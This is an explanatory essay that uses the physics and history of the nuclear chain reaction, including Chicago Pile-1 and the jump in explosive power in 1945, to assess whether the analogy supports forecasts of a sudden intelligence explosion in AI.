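# The Nuclear Chain Reaction as a Model for Sudden Technological Leaps, and Its Use in the Debate over AI

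## Chain reactions, explosives and the three claims in the comparison

In a nuclear chain reaction, the splitting of one atom sets off the splitting of others. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the first evidence that uranium atoms could split. By early 1940 physicists had calculated roughly how much uranium a bomb would need, and in 1945 the United States exploded weapons thousands of times as powerful, weight for weight, as any earlier explosive. Some people who expect artificial intelligence to improve very suddenly cite this history as a precedent.

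The comparison between AI and the nuclear chain reaction raises the questions of whether people can use a theory to foresee a technological leap that past trends give no sign of, and whether the nuclear case shows that AI will make one. Both questions are hard to answer as they stand because the comparison usually mixes three claims, one about uranium, one about weapons and one about what physicists knew in advance.

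### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom has a small, hard core, called the nucleus, inside a cloud of electrons. The cloud is about ten thousand times as wide as the nucleus, based on the sizes given in the US Department of Energy's *Fission Chain Reaction*. The nucleus consists of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. The protons therefore do not repel a neutron, and it can enter even a heavy nucleus such as uranium's.

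Some heavy nuclei become unstable when they absorb a neutron and split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or more new neutrons, according to the National Park Service's Manhattan Project glossary. In uranium, these neutrons may strike other nuclei and split them too, releasing more neutrons. Many neutrons, however, escape through the surface of the material or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split.

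Whether the reaction keeps going therefore depends on the balance between the neutrons that fission releases and those lost without causing another fission. Physicists express this balance as the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. (University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor*, a textbook chapter, equivalently defines k as the ratio of neutrons in one generation to neutrons in the generation before.) When k is below one, the material is subcritical and the reaction dies out; at exactly one, it is critical and the reaction holds steady; above one, it is supercritical and the reaction grows. Material is fissile if its nuclei can split even when struck by slow neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape and setting.

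*Criticality*, a glossary entry from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), uses "critical" to describe a reactor in normal operation, not an emergency. A controlled chain reaction produces heat and power, but an unchecked one could "create an explosion of huge force", according to the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project. Early physicists called their reactors "piles" because they built them by stacking uranium and graphite. The first to sustain a chain reaction was Chicago Pile-1, in December 1942.

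### Measuring an explosive, and measuring a leap

Engineers rate an explosion by its TNT equivalent, the mass of TNT that would release the same energy. A 20-kiloton bomb releases as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT. To compare explosives by weight, engineers use the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to produce the same explosion as one kilogram of the explosive. A compound has a factor of 1.5 if one kilogram of it is equivalent to 1.5 kilograms of TNT.

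To say that this factor "leapt" in 1945, we need some idea of what would have been ordinary. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what we would have expected by extrapolation, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrived. The group wanted to know how often technologies make such leaps, as a baseline for its expectations about AI.

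Suppose the brightest lamp in the world gives 500 units of light in 2000, and the record has been rising by 5 units a year. On that trend, the record would reach 520 units in 2004, but a firm releases a 700-unit lamp that year. The extra 180 units would have taken another 36 years at the old rate, so the discontinuity is 36 years.

AI Impacts calls a step of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from an established trend, since a departure from a few scattered data points is not surprising. Delayed catching up does not count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a technology that stands still for a century and then makes all of the century's expected progress at once, which is a discontinuity of zero.

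The result in years depends heavily on how fast progress was before the step. If the lamp record had been rising by half a unit a year, the same 700-unit lamp would have been 396 years early. A very large number of years can therefore reflect a large step, slow earlier progress, or both. The result also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. If the lamps had been improving by a compounding 1 percent a year, the discontinuity would be about 30 years instead of 36. The difference is small here, but it can be large. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential.

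Whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity also depends on the quantity measured. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds a discontinuity of around seven thousand years in relative effectiveness, but no clear gain in explosive power per dollar.

A discontinuity is also different from a lasting speed-up. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the land speed record went from rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year to rising by 164. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in that record when it measured against linear progress across all the data, though it found a few of 12 to 25 years when it split the history into separate trends. The distinction matters for AI because a forecast of much faster progress is easily confused with a forecast of one large step.

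### AI that improves AI research

The AI side of the comparison depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI makes AI research more productive and that research produces better AI. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats this as a property of a whole research system, including its laboratories, computers and human staff, rather than of a single machine rewriting itself. AI agents already write and debug code, propose experiments and analyse results for the people who build the next models. If the next models do this work better, they will make the research more productive in turn.

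An intelligence explosion is the hypothetical outcome of this loop in which each generation of AI produces a more capable successor until AI far exceeds human ability. Burtsev traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good.

*AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015) compares AI to a pile of uranium, in a version of the analogy that Grace attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Adding fissile material to a pile has little effect until the pile reaches critical mass, after which the chain reaction moves much faster than the people who assembled it. Similarly, adding intelligence to an AI system might have little effect up to some critical level, beyond which improvements would set off further improvements faster than people could follow.

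### Three claims

Grace wrote her essay because she thought readers were drawing the wrong lesson from this. They remembered that AI was supposed to be like nuclear weapons and that nuclear weapons were a huge leap, so they concluded that AI would probably be a huge leap too. But the analogy she describes is about how a single pile behaves, not about the leap in the history of explosives. People often add a third claim, that physicists saw it all coming. Each of the three claims applies to AI only if something in AI corresponds to it.

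| Claim | In the nuclear case | What would have to hold for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | A single pile changes its behaviour sharply when k passes one | AI research has a point beyond which improvements amplify one another instead of petering out |
| Jump | Explosives as a technology leapt in 1945, far off their earlier trend | Some important measure of AI leaps many years ahead of its earlier trend |
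| Foresight | Physicists predicted both from theory and small experiments | Researchers can work out where the threshold lies, or how large the jump will be, before it happens |

A threshold doesn't have to bring a jump. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, as Grace points out, and in the centuries before 1945 they never produced anything like the nuclear leap. Suppose splitting a uranium nucleus released no more energy than a chemical reaction does, but neutrons still multiplied in the same way. A pile would still become self-sustaining at a critical size, but a weapon based on it would have little practical use. Physicists faced a milder version of this problem around 1940. According to the American Institute of Physics history *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, it was becoming clear that a chain reaction running on slow neutrons was possible, and that a bomb working that way would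 be prohibitively heavy and give only a small explosion.

Jumps also happen without a threshold of this kind. By AI Impacts' count, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message across the ocean 2,085 years ahead of its trend. The cable involved no chain reaction. It replaced ships with electric signals, which are enormously faster. Grace explains the leap in explosives in much the same way, as a move from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources on very different scales with no alternatives in between.

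A nuclear explosive needs a certain amount of concentrated fissile material to work at all. This threshold may have helped to cause the jump from TNT to the bomb by ruling out weaker nuclear weapons in between. It may therefore explain why the gain came all at once instead of over a few years, but it accounts for very little of the gain's size. Grace points out that nobody knew that concentrating fissile uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first nuclear detonation. Even if nuclear weapons had started small and grown steadily stronger over that period, explosives would still have advanced by around a thousand years of ordinary progress in each year.

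Foresight is also a separate claim. A threshold can exist without anyone predicting it, as uranium had a critical mass long before anyone knew that it could split. A sound theory can also rule out a leap. If fission had released too few neutrons, physicists could have used the same reasoning to show, correctly, that no pile of any size would sustain a chain reaction.

The claim that "theory foretold the bomb" is also true of the last six or seven years before 1945, but much less true of the period before that. Physicists had known for decades that the nucleus held enormous energy, but they had no clear path to it, and AIP calls fission "a totally unanticipated phenomenon" at the time of its discovery. Their work after the discovery was impressive. In March 1939 three separate groups, one in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, measured how many neutrons a fission releases and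 found enough for a chain reaction.

In Burtsev's model, which has a threshold much like k = 1, fast AI progress and self-amplification can likewise each occur without the other. More money, computing power or human effort can speed up AI research that remains subcritical. A system can also cross the threshold while its growth still looks ordinary, and it can drop back below the threshold later as further progress gets harder. This is a mathematical model, not a measurement of any laboratory, but it shows that rapid AI progress would not by itself establish that a chain reaction was under way.

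Grace finds "no obvious analog in AI" for the jump. A close counterpart would be a method of building AI so much more productive than present ones, with nothing workable in between, that its first success landed far above the trend. Her 2015 observation doesn't prove that no such method exists, but anyone who uses the 1945 leap as evidence about AI has to say what in AI corresponds to nuclear energy.

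People who expect an intelligence explosion usually expect the leap to come by a different route, with AI research crossing a threshold that produces it. That argument may be good, but the history of the bomb only weakly supports it. A pile's threshold is a precedent for sudden self-sustaining growth, and the leap in explosives is a precedent for a technology breaking with its trend. But that leap came mostly from the energy in the nucleus, so it is not much of a precedent for self-sustaining growth causing a break in trend.

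To foresee a chain reaction, the physicists of 1939 could count neutrons. For AI, the corresponding quantity would be how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Burtsev writes that existing evaluations do not yet identify this effect.

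## How a pile crosses from inert to self-sustaining

A physicist can calculate k for a pile of uranium by counting what happens to its neutrons. Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who led the work on the first pile, assumed 2.2 neutrons per fission, so 100 fissions release 220 neutrons. If 11 escape, 109 are absorbed inside the pile without causing fission (in the uranium, the surrounding materials and their impurities), and 100 cause new fissions, k is exactly one.

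Builders can raise k by wasting fewer neutrons inside the pile. They use very pure materials and surround the uranium with a moderator, a light material such as graphite that slows neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium. They can also make the pile bigger, so that a smaller share of neutrons escapes. Fissions release neutrons throughout the volume, but neutrons escape only through the surface, and volume grows faster than surface area.

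An infinitely large pile would lose no neutrons through its surface, so its k is the upper limit for a given arrangement of materials. If that limit is below one, no pile with that arrangement can sustain a chain reaction, whatever its size. If the limit is a little above one, there is a finite size at which k equals one.

### What a small difference in k does

Each generation multiplies the number of neutrons by k, so n generations multiply it by kⁿ. The table compares a pile slightly below the threshold with one slightly above it.

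| Generations | k = 0.9994 | k = 1.0006 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.994 | 1.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | 403 |
| 100,000 | about 10⁻²⁶ | about 10²⁶ |

After ten generations, the two piles are still hard to tell apart. After 10,000, a million neutrons have dwindled to about 2,500 in one pile and grown to about 400 million in the other. The last row is only arithmetic, since a real pile would run out of neutrons in the first case and overheat in the second. As a pile grows, k rises smoothly from just under one to just over one, and this tiny difference, repeated over many generations, produces opposite outcomes.

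### The steady level below the threshold

A subcritical pile isn't silent, because uranium emits a few neutrons on its own. Suppose that this source supplies S neutrons in each generation. At any moment the pile then holds the S new neutrons, plus Sk descended from the previous generation's supply, plus Sk² from the one before that, and so on. For k below one the sum settles at

S(1 + k + k² + ...) = S/(1 − k).

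At k = 0.9 the pile multiplies the neutrons from its source by 10, at 0.99 by 100, and at 0.999 by 1,000. The last step raises k by only 0.009 but adds far more neutrons than all the earlier increases in k combined.

The pile also takes longer to settle as k approaches one. It needs about 44 generations to come within 1 percent of its final level at k = 0.9, but about 4,600 at k = 0.999. Anyone testing a nearly critical pile has to wait before deciding whether the count is still rising or has levelled off.

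This gives the builder a measurable warning. In the theory of multiplication, one divided by the count is proportional to 1 − k, so it falls to zero when k reaches one. A builder can plot this inverse against the size of the pile, extend the curve to zero, and read off the critical size before the pile reaches it. The raw count is a poor guide to the threshold because its curve gets steeper and steeper with no obvious end point.

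### Test piles too small to work

Physicists at Columbia University began measuring k in uranium and graphite in July 1941, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). The work moved to Chicago early in 1942, and the physicists built thirty subcritical piles before the final one. None of the thirty could sustain a reaction, but the physicists used each to find the highest k its materials could reach.

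*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), Fermi's wartime report on the first pile, includes an appendix in which his colleagues describe how they did this. They built a column about 8 feet square and 10 feet high, put a neutron source near its base, and placed indium foils at several heights. Neutrons make indium radioactive, so the radioactivity of each foil gave the neutron level at that height.

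The level falls exponentially up the column, because neutrons leak out of the sides. How fast it falls depends on what the uranium contributes. In a column of this width with a ceiling of exactly one, the level would drop by a factor of e, about 2.7, every 58 centimetres. If the uranium more than replaces the neutrons absorbed inside, the drop is gentler. The physicists calculated k from

k ≈ 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²),

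where a is the effective width of the column, b is the distance over which the level drops by a factor of e, and L is a measure of how far a neutron travels before something absorbs it. In one column they found b = 64.5 cm. With a = 257 cm and L² = 666 cm², that gives k = 1.039.

So they concluded from a difference of six or seven centimetres in b that a large enough pile of these materials would work. With another brand of graphite, b was 62.7 cm and k only 1.032. They had too little uranium metal for a whole column, so they replaced four layers of uranium oxide with metal and compared the neutron levels above and below. For a pile using metal throughout, they calculated a k of about 1.07.

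With a ceiling of 1.039, a pile can lose only about 4 percent of its neutrons through its surface and still sustain the reaction, which is why it has to be so large. The graphite and uranium also had to be very pure, and Fermi thought that obtaining enough of both at that purity was probably the greatest single difficulty of the whole development.

### Chicago Pile-1, layer by layer

Work on the final pile began on 16 November 1942 in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Atoms Forge a Scientific Revolution*. The builders stacked graphite bricks in layers about four inches thick, with lumps of uranium in alternate layers. They planned a rough sphere 26 feet across, which would have taken about 75 layers, and kept the best materials for the centre. They enclosed the pile in a tent of balloon cloth so that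 they could pump out the air if it absorbed too many neutrons.

Every night they left an indium foil as near as possible to the centre of the growing pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity. They added no neutron source, because the uranium's own neutrons were enough.

Fermi had to correct the inverse count before using it. Even if the ceiling on k were exactly one, the count at the centre would rise in proportion to the square of the pile's radius. He therefore divided the square of the radius by the count, a ratio that would stay constant in that case. The ratio fell steadily as the pile grew, and he looked for the layer at which it would reach zero.

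The table gives some of his measurements. The last column, calculated from them, shows the layer at which a straight line through each row and the row above would reach zero.

| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius squared ÷ count | Forecast critical layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47 or 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | about 50 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 55 |
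| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |
| 57 | no steady level | | |

Extrapolating the raw count would have given a much worse forecast. Between layers 15 and 36 the count grew by about 12 percent per layer, a rate that would have brought it to about 5,300 at layer 57. Even the much faster growth between layers 51 and 54 would have brought it to only about 35,000. Both forecasts are for a higher but still steady count, when in fact the count at layer 57 no longer levelled off. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's account of the bomb project, includes a plot of the raw count, which it calls "less useful but more direct and dramatic".

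The inverse plot also gave imperfect forecasts. Fermi's points lie on a curve that flattens as it falls, so a straight line through the early points reaches zero too soon. A builder who relied on that line at layer 25 would have expected criticality eight or nine layers before it happened. An early forecast is safer than a late one, and the forecast improved as the pile grew.

The test piles erred the other way. After the run, Fermi averaged their results over the materials in the finished pile, compared them with what he had observed, and found that they had understated k by about 0.003 or 0.004. His figures imply that they would have put the critical radius at about 367 centimetres, when it was actually about 355. An error of 3 percent is impressive for columns that could never have gone critical themselves, but it amounts to about three layers, so a builder relying on the test piles alone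 would have made the pile critical without expecting to.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, correctly writes that Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. Fermi based this calculation on measurements rather than working only from first principles. The test piles showed that a pile of roughly this size would work, and counts from the pile itself located the layer. According to *The First Reactor*, measurements on the partly built pile allowed Fermi to name the critical point "almost to the exact brick" days before completion.

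In case their forecast was wrong, the builders also inserted strips of cadmium, which strongly absorbs neutrons, well before the critical layer. They took the strips out once a day to check how close the pile was to critical. Any single strip could keep the finished pile subcritical. The builders stopped at layer 57, about one layer past the critical size, and with all the cadmium out the pile had a k of about 1.0006. If no neutrons had escaped, its materials would have given an average k of about 1.054, so roughly one neutron in twenty was escaping.

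### The run of 2 December 1942

On the morning of 2 December, Fermi had all the cadmium removed except one strip, which the physicist George Weil pulled out by hand in stages. Moving the strip changed k, as changing the pile's size did, but with much finer control.

At 10:37 Weil pulled the strip out until 13 feet remained inside the pile. The neutron counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart recorder climbed. Fermi pointed to a spot on the chart and said the trace would level off there, and within a few minutes it did. Weil pulled the strip out another foot, then another six inches, and each time the count rose and settled. Albert Wattenberg, a physicist on the team, recalled in Time that it always levelled off at the value Fermi had anticipated. These predictions tested the theory more strongly than the final success did, because someone with only a vague belief that something dramatic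 would eventually happen could not have made them.

Just before lunch, a safety rod slammed into the pile because the team had set its trip point too low. The pile was still subcritical. They resumed at two o'clock. At mid-afternoon, Fermi asked for the control rod to be pulled out one more foot and told Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago project, that this time the trace would keep climbing.

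A rising neutron count does not prove that a pile has gone critical, because the count in a pile just below the threshold also climbs for a long time before it levels off. The percentage growth per minute shrinks towards zero in a subcritical pile but stays constant in a supercritical one, so Fermi calculated it on his slide rule, waited, and calculated it again. When he found it constant, he announced that the reaction was self-sustaining.

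### How long it ran, and how fast

Later accounts differ on what happened next. Yudkowsky writes that Fermi kept the pile running for 28 minutes, with the neutron level doubling every two minutes. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the website of a book on the dangers of AI, gives the same figures and a total rise of around 16,000-fold. The arithmetic is correct, since 14 doublings in 28 minutes multiply the level by 16,384, but both the running time and the doubling time are doubtful.

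Fermi reported that with all the cadmium out, the neutron level doubled about every minute. He also gave a "relaxation time", the time the level takes to grow by a factor of e, of about two minutes. These round figures roughly agree, since growth by a factor of e in two minutes means doubling every 83 seconds. The retellings may give a two-minute doubling time because they confuse it with the relaxation time. Two minutes could still be right for the first run if part of the last cadmium strip was inside the pile, but k would then have been below the 1.0006 that both retellings give.

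The running time is even less certain:

- In the main text of *The First Reactor*, the reaction starts at 3:25 p.m. and stops at 3:53, which makes 28 minutes. A footnote corrects the start to 3:36, now the accepted official time, which leaves 17.
- The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* keeps the 3:25 start and the 28 minutes.
- Argonne, the successor to the wartime Chicago laboratory, has published two versions. In *Atoms Forge a Scientific Revolution*, the pile first achieves a self-sustaining reaction at 3:53, after an attempt that had taken 28 minutes. On another Argonne page, it sustains the reaction for 28 minutes.
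- According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Fermi ordered the shutdown after less than five minutes.

Fermi gave no running time, but his figures allow a check on the 16,000-fold rise. By his formula for converting foil counts into power, half a watt, the usual figure for the end of the run, corresponds to about 2.2 million counts a minute. A 16,000-fold rise to that level would have started from about 130 counts a minute, which the unfinished pile had already passed at layer 25. With 57 layers in place and the last strip almost out, the starting level must have been far higher.

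If the pile started from about 12,400 counts, the level at layer 54, it needed only seven or eight doublings to reach half a watt. That would take seven or eight minutes if the level doubled every minute, or about fifteen if it doubled every two minutes. The level cannot have doubled every minute for 28 minutes, because it would have grown more than 200 million-fold. The pile may have operated for 28 minutes in some sense, but it probably did not grow exponentially for that long, and the 16,000-fold rise is probably much too large.

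Accounts also differ on how the experiment ended. In the Department of Energy's accounts, Fermi called for the emergency rod, but in Fermi's own report, the automatic safety device pulled the safety rods in when the pile reached a set level. These discrepancies don't affect the main point, since Fermi also reported that the exponential rise was clearly visible on the chart. They do mean that the precise numbers in the popular story are weaker evidence than the physics behind them.

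### Delayed neutrons

A doubling time of a minute is surprisingly long for a nuclear reaction. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes ln 2/ln 1.0006, or about 1,156, generations. In a graphite pile, a neutron takes very roughly a thousandth of a second to slow down and split another nucleus. If every generation took that long, the reaction would have doubled about every 1.2 seconds, or about fifty times in the first minute.

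It did not, because a small share of neutrons arrive late. Most come out at the moment of fission, and physicists call these prompt neutrons. The rest are delayed neutrons, which some of the fragments of the split nucleus emit seconds or even minutes later. For uranium the delayed share is about 0.65 percent, and the average delay is about 13 seconds. The average time between generations is then

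0.9935 × 0.001 + 0.0065 × 13 ≈ 0.086 seconds,

nearly all of it due to the delayed neutrons. Multiplying by 1,156 generations gives a doubling time of about 100 seconds. This is a crude average, since the delays vary widely, but it comes close to what Fermi measured. Fewer than one neutron in a hundred slowed the pile down by a factor of more than eighty.

The pile was even slower close to the threshold. With the control strip one centimetre from its critical position, Fermi found a relaxation time of about four hours. An operator could hold the power constant just by moving the strip a centimetre or two occasionally. The team had built an automatic regulator but hardly used it because manual control was so easy.

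Delayed neutrons limit the reaction's growth only while k stays below about 1.0065. They make up 0.65 percent of the neutrons from fission, so prompt neutrons alone give a multiplication factor of 0.9935k. At k = 1.0006 that factor is about 0.994, so prompt neutrons cannot sustain the reaction by themselves, and its growth depends on the delayed ones. At k of about 1.0065 the prompt factor reaches one, and the pile is prompt critical. Above that point, the reaction can grow on prompt neutrons alone.

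*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* describes a hypothetical unforeseen effect that pushes k to 1.02. The prompt factor would then be about 1.013, and the pile's power would double about every twentieth of a second. The safety rods took about two seconds to go in, long enough for nearly forty doublings, although heat would probably have damaged the pile or changed its k well before the last of them.

The same retelling describes the margin of 0.65 percent as the difference between a useful reactor and one that explodes. The margin is real, and it is alarmingly narrow for an engineer who needs k slightly above one to raise the power at all. But the word "explodes" can mislead, because a pile that runs on slowed neutrons would tear itself apart or catch fire long before it released energy on the scale of an atomic bomb. Physicists around 1940 expected little from a slow-neutron weapon for the same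 reason.

Yudkowsky suggests that if Fermi had assumed 57 layers would behave much like 56, the result would have been disastrous for students at the University of Chicago. That is true if the builder had left the pile running overnight, but the danger would have developed more slowly than the remark implies. If a pile's power starts at half a watt and doubles every minute, it takes about 21 minutes to reach a million watts, provided nothing changes k on the way. Pushing in a single cadmium strip at any time before then would have stopped the reaction. Continuing to add layers with no cadmium in place would have been much more dangerous. If each further layer had added another 0.0006 to k, about ten more would have made the pile prompt critical, and the original plan called for eighteen more.

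## Why explosive power jumped in 1945, and what a trend line would have shown

The multiplication factor determines whether a chain reaction keeps going, but it doesn't affect how much energy each fission releases. The bomb was so much stronger than TNT much more because of that energy than because the reaction crossed the threshold for sustaining itself.

### The gap between chemical and nuclear energy

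Physicists measure the energy of single atomic events in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. A chemical explosion rearranges the bonds between atoms, which have energies of a few eV each. A molecule of TNT releases about 10 eV when it explodes, while a uranium nucleus releases about 200 million eV when it splits.

A TNT molecule weighs almost as much as a uranium atom, so the ratio is about the same per kilogram as per event. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 megajoules (million joules). A kilogram of uranium would release about 82 million megajoules if every nucleus split, roughly 20 million times as much.

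Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, lists the energy stored in a range of materials. This is a selection from her list:

| Material | Source of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gunpowder | Chemical | 3 |
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Petrol | Chemical | 44 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
| Tritium | Radioactive decay | 584,000 |
| Uranium | Fission | 80,620,000 |

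Nothing on the list lies between hydrogen and tritium, which differ by a factor of about 4,100. The gap is even wider for explosives. Hydrogen and petrol have much higher figures than TNT because theirs leave out the oxygen they take from the air, whereas an explosive has to carry its own. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, releases its decay energy over years, far too slowly for an explosion.

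Grace suggests that the gap exists because chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force and nuclear reactions draw on the strong force. This is roughly right, although most of the energy of fission comes from the electrical repulsion between protons. The strong force holds the protons together until the nucleus splits, and the repulsion then drives the two halves apart.

### Why Fat Man was only 4,500 times as strong as TNT

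Fission releases 20 million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but the first bombs were only thousands of times stronger than TNT for their weight. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, weighed 4,656 kilograms and had a yield of 21 kilotons, give or take 10 percent, according to Atomic Archive's *Fat Man Being Readied*. Each kilogram of the bomb therefore released as much energy as about 4,500 kilograms of TNT.

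Two things account for the difference. First, only part of the plutonium split. The bomb contained 6.19 kilograms of it, according to White Sands Missile Range Museum's *Special Mission 16* (2024), and about one kilogram fissioned, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Little Boy and Fat Man*. This lowers the factor from about 20 million to about 3.4 million for each kilogram of plutonium. Second, plutonium made up only about 1/750 of the bomb's weight, which lowers the factor to about 4,500 for each kilogram of the bomb. Conventional explosive made up about half of the remaining weight.

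Fat Man released only about 0.02 percent of the energy that its own weight in plutonium could have provided. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, calls Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima three days earlier, "still a very crude nuclear bomb". Designers had a lot of room to improve. Grace writes that by 1960 the best weapons, which used fusion (the joining of light nuclei) as well as fission, were 5 million times as strong as TNT. In the fifteen years after the jump, their strength relative to TNT rose by another factor of about 1,100, doubling roughly every eighteen months.

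### The forecast from the trend

By 1940, nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as TNT by weight. AI Impacts' series of pre-nuclear explosives starts with gunpowder, around the year 800, and ends in 1942 with hexanitrobenzene, the strongest it found. By weight, standard tables rate gunpowder at about 0.55 times the strength of TNT and hexanitrobenzene at about 1.8 times.

An exponential curve through those two points rises by about 0.1 percent a year and doubles about every 670 years. A forecaster who extended it to 1945 would have predicted a factor of about 1.81, but the actual figure was 4,500. Growing from 1.81 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven doublings, or about 7,500 years at the old rate, which is close to AI Impacts' result of around 7,000.

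A trend line would have missed the bomb even if it had left out the Middle Ages, which may be a poor guide to modern chemistry. If we assume, very generously, that the whole improvement from gunpowder to hexanitrobenzene had happened since the discovery of nitroglycerin in 1847, the growth rate would be about 1.25 percent a year. The forecast for 1945 would still be below 1.9, and the trend would not have reached the bomb's power until about 630 years later.

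AI Impacts also tried an exponential curve fitted without gunpowder, and a straight line, and says that both give more than three thousand years. A straight line through the two points used here gives about four million years. The number of years therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve and data points, but no reasonable curve through these data would have led anyone to expect the bomb.

The data are thin. AI Impacts took them from an online timeline of explosives and a list on Wikipedia, and left out many improvements between 800 and 1942. It checked that no explosive before Fat Man was more powerful than hexanitrobenzene, so the missing entries matter only if they would change the trend. It did not look for other discontinuities in the series.

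It also treated Fat Man as the first nuclear weapon. Little Boy yielded about 15 kilotons and weighed about 4,400 kilograms, so its factor was only about 3,400, but using it instead would reduce the result by less than 300 years.

Another choice makes the jump look too small. AI Impacts divided Fat Man's yield by the weight of the whole bomb, but its figures for chemical explosives count only the weight of the explosive. Grand Slam, the heaviest British bomb of the war, weighed about 9,900 kilograms and exploded with the force of 6,500 kilograms of TNT, or 0.66 kilograms of TNT per kilogram of bomb. By the same measure, Fat Man was about 6,800 times as powerful per kilogram.

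Someone following the trend would have been about right on chemical explosives. Octanitrocubane, which chemists first made more than half a century after the war, is estimated to be about 2.4 times as powerful as TNT by weight. But they would have wrongly assumed that the next explosive would be chemical, and a thousand years of data on chemical explosives could not have corrected that assumption.

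### Whether the first nuclear weapons could have been feeble

A large store of energy doesn't guarantee a large initial jump in performance. As Grace points out, the first jet-propelled cars to take the land speed record were only slightly faster than the cars they beat. The first nuclear weapons might likewise have used their energy so inefficiently that they were barely more powerful than TNT.

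She argues that they couldn't easily have done so because of the critical mass. A designer can make a nuclear weapon weaker for its weight by using less fissile material, making the whole device smaller or containing it less well. Each of these changes also wastes neutrons, and a device that wastes too many stays subcritical. She thinks that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years and worked on them a little each year, they would have gone straight from having no nuclear weapons to having powerful ones.

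This is consistent with her earlier argument that the threshold explains very little of the jump, because how much a threshold explains depends on how fast people would have crossed the gap without it. The earlier argument was about the few years that actually passed between the discovery of fission and the bomb. In an imaginary history where research went slowly, the threshold would matter a great deal, because it would rule out centuries of gradual improvement.

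A commenter on Grace's post objected that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily weak. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT, which is within the range of conventional explosions. The reply was that Grace meant power for a given weight. The Davy Crockett's warhead weighed only about 23 kilograms, so it was still about 430 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. It also took more than a decade of further development after the first bomb, so it was not really a step toward it.

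The objection does show that "impossible" would be too strong. If only a fifth of a gram of Fat Man's plutonium had split, the bomb would have been about as strong as TNT by weight. But this matters only if a weak weapon would have been much easier to make, a point also made in the reply to the commenter. If it had cost as much as a strong one, nobody would have built it first.

The costs suggest that a weaker bomb wouldn't have been much easier to build. AI Impacts cites a figure that 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending went on building factories and producing fissile material, which a weak bomb also needs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly argues in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that you can't really make nuclear weapons cheaper by making them weaker or less reliable. He thinks the case for a discontinuity is much stronger for nuclear weapons than for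 any other technology, partly because of the energy gap.

Grace thinks the lack of weak versions of the bomb might also help explain why the United States spent so much so quickly, about 1 percent of a year's GDP by her estimate. If toothpaste came only in large buckets, people would buy a bucket, even though they would prefer a small tube. She calls her explanations speculative, and the war was also an obvious reason to hurry.

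### Energy per dollar

Weight matters a great deal to whoever has to carry a bomb, but a government also has to pay for it. AI Impacts therefore compared the cost of explosive energy, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs by 1946, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs by 1946, average cost | $111,000 |
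| US plan for 3,000 nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

The marginal cost is the cost of one more bomb once the factories exist. AI Impacts took its estimate of this cost from an anecdote in which an admiral asked Charles Sweeney, the pilot, what the bomb had cost just before take-off for Nagasaki, and Sweeney answered, "About $25 million." That is about $335 million in 2014 dollars, for an explosion equivalent to roughly 20,000 tons of TNT. For the average cost, AI Impacts divided the project's total cost, about $20 billion, by the nine bombs the United States had produced by the end of its 1946 tests.

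A new atomic bomb delivered about 40 percent less energy per dollar than TNT, or about 90 percent less counting development costs. The much lower cost in the last row came decades later, and AI Impacts calls that figure very approximate.

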